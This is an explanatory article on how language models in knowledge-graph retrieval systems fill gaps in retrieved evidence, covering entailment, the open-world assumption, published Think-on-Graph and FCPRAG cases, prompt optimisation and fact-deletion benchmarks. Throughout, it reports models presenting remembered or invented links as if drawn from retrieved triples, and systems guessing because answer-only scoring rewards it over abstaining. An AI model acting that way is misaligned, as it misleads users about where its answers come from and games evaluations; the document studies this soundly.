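# How language models fill gaps in knowledge-graph evidence with unsupported inferences

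## What it means for an answer to be supported by a knowledge graph

A knowledge graph stores facts about people, places, organisations and other things in a form that software can search. Freebase and Wikidata are two public examples. Each fact is a triple, written (head entity, relation, tail entity), as in (Kenya, currency used, Kenyan shilling). The tail of one triple can be the head of another, so the triples form a network.

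Language models can answer many questions without a knowledge graph by using their parametric knowledge, which is what they learned in training. That knowledge contains errors and stops at a certain date. Developers therefore often fetch relevant facts when a question arrives and place them in the model's prompt, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. When the facts are triples from a knowledge graph, the technique is called KG-RAG. *Knowledge Graphs, Large Language Models, and Hallucinations* (Lavrinovics, Biswas and colleagues, 2024) presents knowledge graphs as a promising way to fill gaps in what a model knows and make its answers more reliable. It adds that if the model uses the triples effectively, a reader can also map its output back to the graph and cross-check it.

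The retrieved triples often lack something the question needs. The model can then abstain by answering that the evidence does not settle the question, or it can supply the missing link itself. Gap-filling means asserting a link that the retrieved evidence neither contains nor entails.

### One link present, one link missing

To answer the question "Who coaches the team that Steve Bisciotti owns?", a KG-RAG system first matches the name "Steve Bisciotti" to an entry in the graph. This is the topic entity, the entity named in the question from which the search starts. The system then retrieves triples by following relations outward from that entry, and each step along a relation is called a hop. It adds the triples to the prompt, and the model generates an answer. *LSP-RAG* (2026) groups these operations into two steps, retrieval and prompt integration, and argues that performance depends largely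 on finding and ranking the right triples.

The coach question takes two hops, from Bisciotti to his team and from the team to its coach. *Way to Specialist* (2024), a paper on language models that extend a graph as they answer, prints this question with three retrieved triples. Two of them connect Bisciotti to the Baltimore Ravens as owner, and one records that he founded a company called Allegis Group. The chain therefore stands like this:

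- (Steve Bisciotti, teams owned, Baltimore Ravens): present
- (Baltimore Ravens, head coach, ?): missing

The paper also prints an answer, a worked example included in the prompt for the model to imitate and adapted from a KG-RAG method called Think-on-Graph. It shows how people designed the prompt, not how any model behaved. In the example, the coach is "not explicitly mentioned" in the triples, the team is the Ravens, and "additional knowledge" can fill in what is missing. The example then picks John Harbaugh from four options, one of which is Donald Trump. In a companion prompt, which also asks whether the available information is sufficient, the same answer begins with "No" and still picks Harbaugh.

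Another demonstration in the same prompt has no gap. The question is which currency is used in the country containing Rift Valley Province, and the triples link the province to Kenya and Kenya to the Kenyan shilling. *Simple Is Effective* (2024) prints a real model response that also has no gap. The model cites one triple linking the mascot Hank to the Milwaukee Brewers and another linking the Brewers to Miller Park.

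In 2024, Harbaugh was the right answer to the question of who coaches the Ravens. CBS Sports reported that the Ravens fired him on January 6, 2026, after 18 seasons, and that the New York Giants then hired him. Jesse Minter succeeded him, and the team announced the appointment on January 22 in a post quoted by TSN (2026). During the 2026 season, the club's site published *Jesse Minter Talks About Trials in His First Year as Head Coach*. Minter may not remain the right answer for long either, since Shaffer (2026), in *Ravens GM Eric DeCosta*, described the season on November 30 as one of the most disappointing in the club's history.

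The club's announcement, *Ravens Name Jesse Minter Fourth Head Coach In Franchise History*, quotes Bisciotti as owner, so the ownership link has not changed. The retrieved triples are as true now as they were in 2024, and none of them conflicts with the name Harbaugh. A model whose training data ends before January 2026 was trained on text from 18 seasons that names Harbaugh as head coach, which is no longer true. None of the demonstration's four options is correct any longer.

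### Entailment and plausible inference

Let *E* be the set of retrieved triples. *E* supports a statement if it contains or entails that statement. It entails a statement if the statement is true in every possible situation where all the triples in *E* are true. The shilling answer passes this test, but the Harbaugh answer fails because Bisciotti could own the Ravens no matter who coached them.

A knowledge graph entails slightly more than its triples literally state. If Bisciotti's teams include the Ravens, then the Ravens' owners include Bisciotti. The demonstration prints one of its ownership triples in reverse, with Bisciotti as the head of an "owner" relation that should start from a team. In *Simple Is Effective*, the same relation runs from the Texas Rangers to their owner, Tom Hicks. Most readers will correct the error without noticing that doing so goes slightly beyond the evidence.

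A plausible inference is weaker, because the evidence makes the conclusion likely but doesn't guarantee it. *Ontology-Aware Prompting for Knowledge Graph Construction from Text* (Tiwari, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026), which is about extracting triples from text rather than answering questions, uses a sentence that describes Albert Einstein as a theoretical physicist born in Ulm, Germany. Concluding from this sentence that Einstein's nationality was German would be a plausible inference, since people often hold the nationality of their birthplace. The paper's own example is the triple (Albert Einstein, nationality, Swiss), which it classes as a hallucination. The triple is historically true, but the sentence gives no reason to believe it.

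The model recalls the step to Harbaugh, as it does the Swiss triple. The ownership triples only identify the team whose coach it has to recall.

Researchers often test for support with textual entailment models, which, as Lavrinovics and colleagues explain, compare a language model's output with a set of known facts and classify the relation between the two. These classifiers learn mostly from the judgments of human annotators, who bring background knowledge to a text. For example, most annotators would accept that "the Ravens have a head coach" follows from "the Ravens are a professional football team", although strict logic would require a rule that every professional football team has a head coach. Researchers have to decide in each study how much background knowledge to allow, and a stricter standard classifies more of the same outputs as unsupported.

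### A list of neighbours

The same prompt contains a question about which nations border the country whose national anthem is the National Anthem of Bolivia. The retrieved triples link the anthem to Bolivia through an unnamed entry in the graph. They also give the anthem's composer and lyricist, but no borders. The demonstration also includes a statement that this information is missing, and its answer is Brazil, picked from a list of four countries.

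"Borders" is a set-valued relation, meaning that one head entity can have several correct tails. This creates a difficulty that the coach question did not have and that the multiple-choice format hides. Bolivia, for example, borders Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Paraguay and Peru. If retrieval had returned only the triples (Bolivia, borders, Brazil) and (Bolivia, borders, Peru), the evidence would support the statements that Bolivia borders Brazil and that it borders Peru. It would not support "Bolivia's neighbours are Brazil and Peru", because that would also mean Bolivia has no other neighbours.

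No border triple can express the claim that the two listed countries are Bolivia's only neighbors. Adding (Bolivia, borders, Chile) to the evidence would make that claim false while leaving the two original triples true. The two triples alone therefore don't show whether the list is complete. The same is true of a list of any length, so even all five border triples together do not entail that the list is complete.

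An empty result can mean that there is nothing to find or that the search failed. *Prompting as Probing* (2022), a paper on drawing facts out of language models, includes a demonstration in which an empty list is the full answer for the neighbours of Fiji, an island state. A search that failed to find any of Bolivia's borders would also return an empty list. Whether an answer is complete also depends on how the relation is defined. The same set of demonstrations lists Venezuela as a neighbour of Dominica, which is an island. *KoRC* (2023), a reading-comprehension benchmark, defines the relation to include borders "either by land or water". Prompts seldom include such definitions with the triples.

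Lists from parametric knowledge can also be incomplete without being marked as such. A demonstration in *Beyond Chains* (2025) lists France's neighbours, "Based on my own knowledge", as Belgium, Germany, Italy and Switzerland, omitting Spain and Luxembourg. The question is which neighbour has an airport serving the Dutch city of Nijmegen, so the omissions do no harm provided the right country is among the four, but they would make an answer to "how many countries border France?" wrong.

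### Missing does not mean false

The argument about Bolivia relies on the open-world assumption, under which a fact missing from the graph may still be true. The closed-world assumption treats missing facts as false. That suits an airport departure board, where a flight that is not listed is not leaving, but applying it to the Bisciotti triples would imply that the Ravens have no coach.

The open-world reading is safer for general-purpose graphs because, as *MissDiag* (2026) notes, real graphs are sparse, unevenly populated and often missing facts that multi-hop questions need. Under this reading, however, a candidate for an empty slot may be true or false, and there is a proof that the graph alone cannot distinguish true additions from false ones. A developer can treat part of the graph as complete where somebody vouches for it, for example by recording that Bolivia has exactly five land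 neighbours. Without such a record, the cautious answer to the neighbours question is to list the countries found and add that there may be more.

### True, false, supported, unsupported

Truth and support vary independently. Suppose that someone asks the coach question during the 2026 season:

| Answer | The evidence names this man as coach | The evidence gives only the owner |
|---|---|---|
| Jesse Minter | true and supported | true but unsupported |
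| John Harbaugh | false but supported | false and unsupported |

The false but supported answer comes from an outdated triple. The model has used its evidence correctly, and the error is in the graph. Nobody defends an answer that is both false and unsupported, so the disagreement is about answers that are true but unsupported.

Whether a model may supply a correct name from its own knowledge, without support from the graph, depends on its instructions. The argument for accepting such an answer is that the user wanted a name and got the right one, and a benchmark that compares answers with a key gives it full marks. The prompts in *Way to Specialist* and *Beyond Chains* tell the model to use the triples together with its own knowledge, and *Way to Specialist* counts it as an advantage of stronger models that their internal knowledge lets them search the graph less deeply. *KG-LLM-Bench* (2025),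 a benchmark for reasoning over graphs written out as text, instead instructs the model to "rely exclusively on the information presented in the Knowledge Graph", so the same answer would violate its instructions.

Definitions of hallucination also differ on whether a true but unsupported answer counts. Lavrinovics and colleagues first describe hallucinations as responses that are plausible-sounding "but factually incorrect", which would exclude such an answer. *TRIAGE* (2026), a paper on evaluating graph-based retrieval, defines hallucination as "plausible but unsupported statements", which would include it. Lavrinovics and colleagues later distinguish hallucination with respect to world knowledge from hallucination with respect to the given context, which resolves most of the conflict. Researchers can also measure truth and support separately. *When Correct Edges Cannot Be Verified* (2026)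 scores each triple that a system adds to a graph once for whether it matches a fact the experimenters had deleted, and again for whether a source passage strictly entails it.

The history of the Ravens head coaching job is a good reason to score support and correctness separately. The same model can answer "John Harbaugh" in 2024 and again in late 2026, using the same triples and the same process, but the second answer is wrong because the club has changed coaches. A measure that marks the answer right in 2024 and wrong in 2026 reflects only that change, and would have given no warning beforehand. A supported answer can also go out of date, but it has provenance, a traceable source such as a passage or a triple, so somebody can find the old entry and correct it.

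Recalled knowledge can still be useful. An answer could take the team from the triples and the coach from memory, as long as it makes clear which came from where. The answer is misleading if it presents both links as coming from the graph.

### Where the gap comes from

A link can be missing from the prompt because the graph itself lacks the fact, and better searching cannot fix that. *Beyond Explicit Edges* (2026) points out that any pipeline that copies part of a graph into a prompt has this problem.

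The graph may also hold the fact, but retrieval misses it. For example, a search that collects only triples containing the topic entity, Steve Bisciotti, will never return (Baltimore Ravens, head coach, Jesse Minter). The system has to search again from the Ravens, then rank the coach triple above the team's other triples. According to *LSP-RAG*, existing methods typically treat each triple independently, so they fail to model how one hop depends on another. Searching deeper helps only up to a point. On PubMedQA, a set of biomedical research questions, the system in *Way to Specialist* answered 21.1% correctly at a search depth of one and 32.0% at a depth of three, but 27.5% at a depth of four. The paper attributes the drop to the irrelevant triples that a deeper search brings in.

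Finally, the fact may be out of date. Google closed Freebase to new facts in 2015, when Harbaugh was the Ravens' coach, and many question sets in this field still rely on it. *Graph-Mediated Large Language Model Systems in the Agentic Era* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case, in which a facility changes operator and questions about its current and past operators then need time-specific answers. A coach triple without dates can be used equally well to answer "who coaches the Ravens?" and "who has coached the Ravens?" If a model were given such a triple naming Harbaugh and answered "Minter" from memory, its answer would be correct but unsupported by the graph.

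These causes need different repairs but are hard to distinguish using only the prompt. A fact is missing from the prompt whether the graph lacks it or retrieval missed it, and an outdated fact does not look like a gap at all. *TRIAGE* observes that faults in a graph's construction, in its structure or in retrieval go unnoticed until they cause wrong answers. Gap-filling can hide these faults for longer, because when a model supplies the right coach from memory, there is no wrong answer to investigate.

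## Recorded cases of models filling gaps in retrieved facts

People wrote the Harbaugh answer for a model to imitate, but researchers have also published answers that models themselves produced from incomplete evidence. *Think-on-Graph* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2023) introduced the KG-RAG method that the Harbaugh prompt adapts, and it includes some of the clearest examples. Its experiments used GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, all long superseded, so these examples are no guide to how current models behave.

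### How Think-on-Graph searches a graph

In Think-on-Graph, the language model steers a search through Freebase or Wikidata. One of the paper's examples asks about the majority party in the country whose capital is Canberra. The search runs as follows:

1. The model picks out the topic entity, Canberra.
2. A fixed database query fetches every relation attached to Canberra, in either direction.
3. The model scores the relations by how much they contribute to the question and keeps the best three, here "capital of", "country" and "territory".
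4. Another query fetches the entities at the far end of those relations, here Australia and the Australian Capital Territory.
5. The model scores the entities and again keeps the best.
6. The model judges, Yes or No, whether it can now answer. After a Yes it answers, and after a No the search returns to step 2 from the new entities.

The main experiments kept three paths at a time and stopped after three rounds. A question could take up to 22 calls to the model. Each round used up to seven (three to prune relations, three to prune entities and one to judge whether the evidence was sufficient), and a final call wrote the answer. Pruning keeps the search manageable, but it can also leave a gap in the evidence, because a relation that the model scores too low never reaches the final prompt.

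The step 6 prompt checks whether the model can answer "with these triples and your knowledge", and the answering prompt then has it use "these triples and your own knowledge". The model can therefore pass the check by combining the triples with its parametric knowledge, even though an answer is supported only if the triples yield it alone. This means the model can answer Yes when a link is missing from the triples, which ends the search that might have found that link.

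If three rounds pass without a Yes, the method discards the collected paths and gives the model only the question, so it answers from memory. The model can still refuse to answer, but Sun and colleagues count refusals as errors.

The paper presents the use of memory as a strength. In the Canberra example, the graph has no "majority party" relation, so the search finds (Australia, prime minister, Anthony Albanese) and the model supplies Albanese's party from memory. The answer also assumes that the prime minister's party holds a majority, which the paper doesn't mention. That is usually true, but Labor governed Australia without a majority from 2010 to 2013.

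### Paths that stop short of the answer

One test question asks for the home state of the team whose fight song is "Renegade". Prompting without the graph produced "Florida", because Renegade is also the name of a Florida State mascot. With the graph, the search corrected the team by finding a triple that links the song to the Pittsburgh Steelers, and the model stopped there. Its answer begins "Based on the given knowledge triples", names the Steelers and adds that they are from Pennsylvania. None of the printed paths gives the team's state, which the model supplied from memory.

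Another question was which state contains the college attended by Sampson Salter Blowers, an eighteenth-century lawyer. A variant of the method that picks entities at random instead of scoring them reached Harvard College. The model again began by crediting the retrieved evidence, then wrote that Harvard "is located in Massachusetts". Without the graph, the model had replied that it lacked the information to answer, so a single retrieved fact was enough to make it answer instead of abstaining.

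Both answers are correct, and few readers would ask for a source for either added link. Both also fill gaps, since the wording doesn't distinguish the retrieved step from the remembered one. The missing links were probably in Freebase, because the questions come from ComplexWebQuestions, a multi-hop set built on that graph, and each has a reference query that retrieves its answer. By answering Yes, the model most likely ended the search one hop early.

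In a third case, the model followed the graph and got the answer wrong. The question was where the baseball team whose mascot is the Phillie Phanatic holds spring training. The path runs from the mascot to the Philadelphia Phillies to Bright House Field, and the model answered "Bright House Field". The stadium had since become Spectrum Field, the name the model gave when prompted without the graph. Sun and colleagues list Spectrum Field as the actual name, but that was also out of date, because the New Bing search engine returned BayCare Ballpark when they consulted it in July 2023.

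The triples don't quite support this answer, although it looks like the "false but supported" answer that an old coach triple would produce. The last relation on the path, "arena stadium", doesn't specify spring training, whereas the reference query uses a separate relation for training grounds. The triples entail only that Bright House Field is a stadium of the Phillies, and the model assumed that it was the one the question was about. Sun and colleagues credit the method with finding a shorter route.

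They also sorted the correct answers on three question sets by source. Roughly 20% came from the model's memory alone, about 7% from memory and retrieved paths together, and most of the rest from the paths. The Pennsylvania and Massachusetts answers belong to the 7%. The paper gives no rule for deciding where an answer came from, and an answer like Bright House Field could easily be mistaken for one drawn from the path. The count also leaves out wrong answers, so it misses every case in which the model misremembered the missing link.

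### Remembered facts

The state where a football team is based is a specific fact about a named thing, and a model can learn it from training text. Other published cases involve typical associations, merged entities, and assumed times or places. These categories describe only the link the model added, because a transcript doesn't show how the model arrived at it.

*FCPRAG* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) contains another case about Bolivia's neighbours. The system retrieves text passages instead of triples. It trains a small set of extra weights on each passage, merges those weights into the model, and can also place the passages in the prompt. The question is which countries border the country whose capital is Sucre. One passage, as printed, identifies Sucre as the constitutional capital of Bolivia, and the other two are irrelevant. The prompt includes an instruction to use the passages and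 "combine it with your own knowledge".

The model, Llama-3-8B, listed Brazil, Argentina, Paraguay and Chile, but left out Peru. The scoring program matched "Brazil" from this list to the answer key and awarded full marks, even though the list was incomplete and the borders came from outside the printed evidence.

Zhu and colleagues give another case, in which it is harder to tell whether the model remembered its facts or invented them. The model was asked which of two old films came out first, *Morecambe Church Lads' Brigade At Drill* or *Little Funny Guy*. The retrieved passages, as printed, describe church youth brigades but neither film. The model dated the films to 1908 and 1912, chose the first and received full marks. The score depends only on the choice of film, so neither date had to be right.

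### Typical associations

A model can also add a link that the retrieved facts don't include, because links of that kind usually hold. The best collection of such cases comes from *Using Large Language Models for Zero-Shot Natural Language Generation from Knowledge Graphs* (Axelsson and Skantze, 2023), in which GPT-3.5 was asked to turn sets of seven Wikidata triples about a person into prose, not to answer a question. Each of the 70 sets had three versions: one with the original names, one with names swapped for other real ones, and one with names that GPT-3 had made up.

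The two authors read all 210 texts and found 31 with information that the triples did not contain. The most common addition was that someone was "survived by" a spouse, child or parent. The model also described a person as French because he wrote in French and died in Paris, and said that a Buddhist's parents were Buddhists. Like the inference that Einstein was German, these conclusions are plausible but do not follow from the triples.

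The model made additions in 12 of the 70 texts with original names, 10 of those with swapped names and 9 of those with invented names. The difference is not statistically significant, but 31 cases are too few to rule out a modest one. The additions to texts with invented names cannot come from facts the model recalled about the person, because those characters were made up for the study. They could come from its knowledge of how biographies usually go.

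In *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, Leung, Belbahri and colleagues (2025) built a question-answering system that retrieves text, and they sorted its wrong answers into 16 types. In one example, the model was asked which exchange a company called Retail Emporium trades on, and it answered "The New York Stock Exchange". The retrieved text mentioned New York but no listing, so the model should have abstained.

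In one example of fabricated content, a patient's records describe him as generally healthy before his symptoms began, but the model gave him a history of Parkinson's disease, with tremors, slowed movement and poor balance. No retrieved text mentioned Parkinson's, and all three symptoms are standard in textbook descriptions of the disease.

Leung and colleagues have a separate category, "parametric overreliance", for answers that rely on what the model learned in training. In their example, the model had to give a company's total liabilities, which the documents did not contain. It started with $150 million, subtracted an acquisition, a financing round and an investment, added a restructuring, and arrived at $85 million. The model misapplied a general accounting routine; it could not have remembered the company's liabilities.

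### Merged entities

Models sometimes fill a gap by attaching a fact about one thing to another. *Can Hallucinations Be Useful?* (2026), a paper on multi-hop questions, includes a transcript from GraphAnchor, a method in which the model records what it has read as a small graph. The question was which conference Justin Bannan's college football team currently belongs to. One document reports that he played at Colorado. Another describes the team of Carroll College in Montana, which belongs to the Frontier Conference. The model wrote that Bannan's team belongs to the Frontier Conference and judged its information "sufficient". But its own graph listed Bannan as a Colorado player and Carroll as the Frontier Conference member, with no link between the two facts.

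In a legal example reported by Leung and colleagues, a model was asked what sentences two courts gave to defendants named Ruiz and Ward. It correctly said that Ward received four years. It left out Ruiz's five-year sentence and wrote only that he could appeal "this judgment" within 30 days, as though the two cases were one.

A subtler merger occurs twice in Axelsson and Skantze's list. In both cases, one triple records that an artist has works in a museum's collection, and another that the artist made a certain painting. The model wrote that this painting hangs in the museum. The first triple establishes only that the museum holds some work by the artist, which need not be this painting. The error is easy to miss because both triples are about the same artist and the chain looks complete.

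### Assumed times and places

Triples often lack dates and locations, which are hard to leave out of ordinary prose. In one of the invented sets, the model placed a marriage in the fictional city of Valerusse, which the triples did not connect with the wedding. In another, it put a woman and her child together in Ugolaver, which the triples gave only as her workplace. The child could have been an adult living elsewhere.

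The model also made up a chronological order for a person's jobs, which were given in separate triples. It wrote that a man died while still employed at the technical university in Dresden, although the triples gave his employment and his death as independent facts.

When a question doesn't state a time, it usually means the present. Agrawal, Kumarage and colleagues (2024) reviewed about 435 wrong answers from StructGPT, an earlier KG-RAG system, in *Mindful-RAG*. Asked for the wife of the historian Niall Ferguson, the model gave Sue Douglas, the first name on the list of spouses, instead of Ayaan Hirsi Ali, his wife at the time. The triple naming Douglas was true of an earlier marriage, but the model in effect treated that marriage as current. The graph also held the dates of the marriages, and the reviewers' modified system answered correctly when it retrieved and compared them.

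One example from Leung and colleagues fits none of these categories because the added claim is negative. The model was asked how much a company called Green Fields raised through large-scale financing in December 2018. The retrieved text covered 2018 but not fundraising, and the model answered that the company "did not raise any funds" that month. It applied the closed-world assumption, which treats anything not stated as false, even though nobody had declared the documents complete.

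### Prompts that invite bridging

Think-on-Graph and FCPRAG both prompt the model to add its own knowledge, so their published cases partly show models following instructions. People wrote those instructions, but software can also produce similar ones. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that improves prompts by trial and error. It runs a system on a small batch of training questions and collects transcripts, scores and written feedback. A language model then diagnoses the failures and drafts a new prompt, which the program keeps only if it scores better than the one it revises on the same batch.

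GEPA, which selects prompts by their scores, evolved a prompt for summarising retrieved documents that has the headings "Infer or Generalize When Necessary" and "Bridge Gaps". If the score depends only on the final answer, a correct guess scores as well as a supported answer, so GEPA can keep an instruction to bridge gaps as long as the guesses are right often enough.

GEPA also evolved a prompt for writing the next search query. It tells the model to infer which related entity might supply the missing information and search for it. For example, if the first search finds the population of one parish but the question is about the wider region, the model should look up the region. Inference is much less risky here because a wrong guess wastes only one search, while a wrong guess in a summary is passed to the answering step as if it were retrieved information.

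Optimisation sometimes discourages models from filling gaps. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) includes a winning GEPA prompt for HotpotQA, a multi-hop question set based on Wikipedia, that restricts the model to "ONLY the information in the paragraphs", though it asks for a best guess when the question itself is cut off. A claim-checking prompt in *AgentGrad* (2026), a paper on another optimiser, tells the model to list the parts of a claim that the passages don't support and name the missing fact for each, which can then be searched for.

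Forbidding additions does not reliably prevent them. Axelsson and Skantze's prompts included the sentence "Do not insert any other information or commentary", but GPT-3.5 still added something in about one text in seven. Their study did not test prompts without that sentence, so it cannot show how much the instruction helped.

Some systems also give a model little credit for admitting a gap. In *Mindful-RAG*, Agrawal and colleagues list a StructGPT error in which the model replied "Need More Information" to a question about the name of a San Francisco newspaper. The program had no step for handling that reply, and the question was counted as a failure.

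### Frequency and cause

Researchers choose which cases to print to illustrate a point, so the number of printed cases is not evidence of how common gap-filling is. The larger counts also have limits. Leung and colleagues used an automatic classifier to examine 832 wrong answers on an English question set. It labelled 34 as fabricated content, 6 as failures to abstain and 4 as parametric overreliance, about 5% in total. Leung and colleagues conclude that fabrication is relatively rare.

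Their method, however, assigns each error to a stage of the system before it assigns a type. If the text needed for an answer never reached the model, the method attributes the error to chunking, retrieval or reranking, regardless of what the model wrote. If a model invented a figure after a failed search, the error would probably be among the 229 cases of "missed retrieval", a category defined to include answers that "fabricate information to fill gaps". The analysis covers only wrong answers, so it leaves out correct answers that models gave from memory. The classifier also matched human annotators on the type of error only 40% of the time.

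Axelsson and Skantze's figure of 31 in 210 is a true rate because every text was checked. However, it applies only to one model from 2023 writing short biographies, and a model that has to write fluent prose may add links for reasons that don't arise when it answers a question.

Causes are even harder to determine from a transcript, which records only the prompt and the output. The model may have remembered that the Steelers play in Pennsylvania, or it may have read "Pittsburgh" in the team's name and remembered only where the city is. It might have answered differently if the prompt had not mentioned the model's own knowledge, or if the search had run for one more round. To separate these explanations, a researcher has to control which facts are missing, for example by deleting a known triple and asking the same question again, as later studies did with Think-on-Graph.

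## Experiments that remove facts from the graph

In a deletion experiment, researchers start with a question they can answer from the graph, delete some of the facts that lead to the answer, and ask the question again. They know exactly which facts are missing and can compare the answers before and after. Most of these studies score only whether the answer is correct, so they don't show how the model reached it.

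### Deleting triples on the path to the answer

Xu, He and colleagues (2024), in *Generate-on-Graph*, set the pattern for much of the later work. They sampled 1,000 questions from ComplexWebQuestions and 1,000 from WebQuestionsSP, a Freebase set in which most questions take one hop. Running a question's reference query gives the gold path, the chain of triples from the topic entity to the answer. They then damaged the graph in four steps:

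1. Run the reference query and list the triples on the gold path.
2. Set aside triples that only record a property, such as a height.
3. For each remaining triple, draw a random number between 0 and 1, and delete the triple if the number is no greater than a chosen probability *p*.
4. Delete every other relation between the same two entities, so that a search cannot recover the link by reading it backwards.

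Xu and colleagues deleted each triple independently with probability *p*, using values of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. At *p* = 0.4, both links of a simple two-hop path survive with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, so about 64% of such questions lose at least one link, rather than 40%. The score is Hits@1, the percentage of questions for which the system's top answer is correct.

On ComplexWebQuestions, Think-on-Graph with GPT-3.5 scored 47.2 on the full graph and 37.9 after 40% deletion. GPT-3.5 scored 38.8 with no graph, using chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out its reasoning before answering. Xu and colleagues interpret this as evidence that Think-on-Graph mainly looks answers up and doesn't really combine the graph with the model's own knowledge. The difference between 37.9 and 38.8 is only about nine questions in 1,000, which could easily be chance. But at 80% deletion,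 Think-on-Graph scored 31.4, more than seven points below GPT-3.5 with no graph, and that gap is hard to attribute to chance. With a badly damaged graph, the model seems to have missed some questions that it could have answered from memory.

ChatKBQA fell much further, from 76.5 to 39.3. It lost almost half of its correct answers, compared with a fifth for Think-on-Graph. ChatKBQA uses a fine-tuned model to translate the question into a formal query, then runs the query on the graph. If a triple the query needs is gone, the query fails, and no later step lets a model answer from memory. The two systems differ in other ways, so the comparison isn't clean, but ChatKBQA's loss gives a rough idea of how many paths the deletions broke.

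El Khatib and Difallah (2026), in *Explore-over-Graph*, measured the effect of deletion more directly on WebQuestionsSP by having a language model choose among the relations still attached to the topic entity. The correct first relation was among its choices for 80.2% of questions on the full graph, 35.0% after 40% deletion and 10.5% after 80% deletion. Yet in the tests by Xu and colleagues, Think-on-Graph still answered 55.9% of WebQuestionsSP questions correctly after 80% deletion. Think-on-Graph may have reached some of those answers through other relations, but most of them probably came from the language model's memory.

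### The same questions with no graph

The best way to check how much a system relies on the model's memory is to run it without the graph. Xu and colleagues did this for their system, Generate-on-Graph, which lets the model write missing triples. With Llama-3, it scored 59.6 on the full graph, 54.6 on the damaged graph and 54.0 with no graph. The damaged graph therefore added 0.6 points, or about six more correct answers per 1,000 questions.

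El Khatib and Difallah later repeated the test with newer models. The table gives Hits@1 on ComplexWebQuestions. The last two rows are theirs, and the others come from Xu and colleagues.

| System and model | Full graph | 40% deletion | No graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatKBQA | 76.5 | 39.3 | not applicable |
| Think-on-Graph, GPT-3.5 | 47.2 | 37.9 | 38.8 |
| Generate-on-Graph, GPT-3.5 | 55.7 | 44.3 | 38.8 |
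| Generate-on-Graph, Qwen-1.5 | 63.3 | 49.2 | 47.0 |
| Generate-on-Graph, Llama-3 | 59.6 | 54.6 | 54.0 |
| Generate-on-Graph, GPT-4 | 75.2 | 60.4 | 55.6 |
| Think-on-Graph, GPT-5.5 | 78.0 | 74.1 | 74.0 |
| Think-on-Graph, Claude Opus 4.8 | 72.6 | 68.2 | 62.8 |

GPT-5.5 shows the same pattern as Llama-3, at much higher scores. Deleting 40% of the facts lowered its score by only 3.9 points, but this is not good evidence of robustness because it scored almost the same with no graph. Opus 4.8 differed, scoring 5.4 points higher with the damaged graph than with no graph.

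Scores of 54.6 with a damaged graph and 54.0 without one don't prove that a model answered from memory when it had the graph, although it could have done so for nearly all the questions it got right. The share of questions answered correctly in both runs could be anywhere from 8.6% (54.6 + 54.0 − 100) to 54.0%. The graph may have helped with some questions and misled the model on about as many others, and only a question-by-question comparison would show whether it did.

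The no-graph scores also depend heavily on how the experimenters ask and mark the questions. For GPT-3.5 on ComplexWebQuestions, Xu and colleagues report 38.8 and El Khatib and Difallah report 54.1. Part of the difference may come from marking, since Xu and colleagues did not accept alternative names for an answer on this set. If 54.1 is right, Think-on-Graph with GPT-3.5 did worse than no graph even when the graph was complete. The 15-point gap between the studies is much larger than the 0.9 points by which Think-on-Graph fell below the no-graph baseline, so the two methods can be safely compared only within one study.

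El Khatib and Difallah's system predicts missing links from patterns in the graph. They argue that memory cannot account for its results because the scores without a graph are well below it. This is true for Opus 4.8, where the difference is 6.0 points on the damaged graph. The difference is 1.9 points with GPT-5.5 (75.9 against 74.0) and 1.6 points with GPT-3.5, which seems too small to support the argument.

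### How answer scoring hides gap-filling

One WebQuestionsSP question asks where the Appalachian Mountains run. Xu and colleagues deleted the triple that places the mountains in North America. Think-on-Graph found no path and replied that it needed more information. Generate-on-Graph wrote a new triple that gave North America as the mountains' "start location", and answered "North America". Only Generate-on-Graph's answer counts as correct under Hits@1.

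The first reply was at least an honest report of the evidence. The second may have been a fair inference, because the search had also returned three mountains in the range, though none of the printed triples gives their continent. Hits@1 does not measure any of this. It also scores both abstentions and wrong guesses as zero, so a system can raise its score by guessing whenever it has any chance of being right.

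Sorting the errors afterwards doesn't solve the problem, because an answer reached by an unsupported inference can be marked correct. Xu and colleagues sorted the errors of Generate-on-Graph. Leaving aside correct answers that the scoring program had failed to recognise, the largest group was answers that the model treated as settled although the evidence did not support them. In one case the question was when a team led by Larry Baer last won the World Series. The system found that Baer had led the San Francisco Giants since January 1, 2012, and gave that date as the date of the win, but the reference answer was 2014. Had it been 2012, a more lenient marker might have accepted the system's answer, and the same faulty step would not have been counted as an error.

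Some researchers have started to measure the graph's contribution separately. *TRIAGE* adopts KG Net Impact, a measure of how much better grounded the answers are with the retrieved triples than without them. El Khatib and Difallah measured the share of answers that were backed by a retrieved chain. For the search method Plan-on-Graph, that share fell as they deleted more triples. The share is harder to interpret for their own system, because its chains can include predicted links that the graph doesn't contain.

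### BRINK: deleting only what a rule can restore

Random deletion may also leave too little in the graph to answer the question, in which case a lower score isn't a failure of reasoning. *What Breaks Knowledge Graph based RAG?* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) raises this objection and introduces BRINK, a benchmark designed to avoid the problem. The final version appeared at EACL, a computational linguistics conference, in March 2026.

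One approach is to delete a fact only if it can be inferred from other facts in the graph. Suppose the graph states that Justin Bieber has the parent Jeremy Bieber, that Jeremy has the child Jaxon, and that Jaxon is Justin's brother. After deleting the third fact, researchers can still ask who Justin's brother is and expect a system to work it out from the other two.

To find such cases on a large scale, Zhou and colleagues used AMIE3, a program that searches a graph for rules of the form "if these premises hold, so does this conclusion". AMIE3 judges a rule by counting:

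- **Support** is the number of the rule's conclusions that the graph contains along with the premises for them.
- **Confidence** is the support divided by the number of cases in which the graph contains the premises, whether or not it contains the conclusion.

If the premises of a rule hold in 1,000 cases and the graph also contains the conclusion in 300 of them, the rule's support is 300 and its confidence is 0.3. Rules needed a confidence of at least 0.3 to be included in BRINK, and each also had to account for at least a tenth of the triples with the relation in its conclusion.

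For each rule, Zhou and colleagues took up to 30 cases in which the graph contained both the premises and the conclusion. They deleted the conclusion and kept the premises, checking that no deletion removed a premise another case needed. GPT-4 then wrote a question about each deleted triple. The questions cover three graphs, which are a synthetic one about family relations, a subset of Freebase called FB15k-237, and Wikidata5m, which has over 20 million triples. To stop models from answering from memory, the main tests replace every entity's name with a random number, so Barack Obama might become "39".

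A question can have several correct answers, and usually only some of them lose their triple. BRINK calls the answer behind the deleted triple the hard answer, and uses three related scores:

- **Hits@Any** is the share of questions for which the system gives at least one correct answer.
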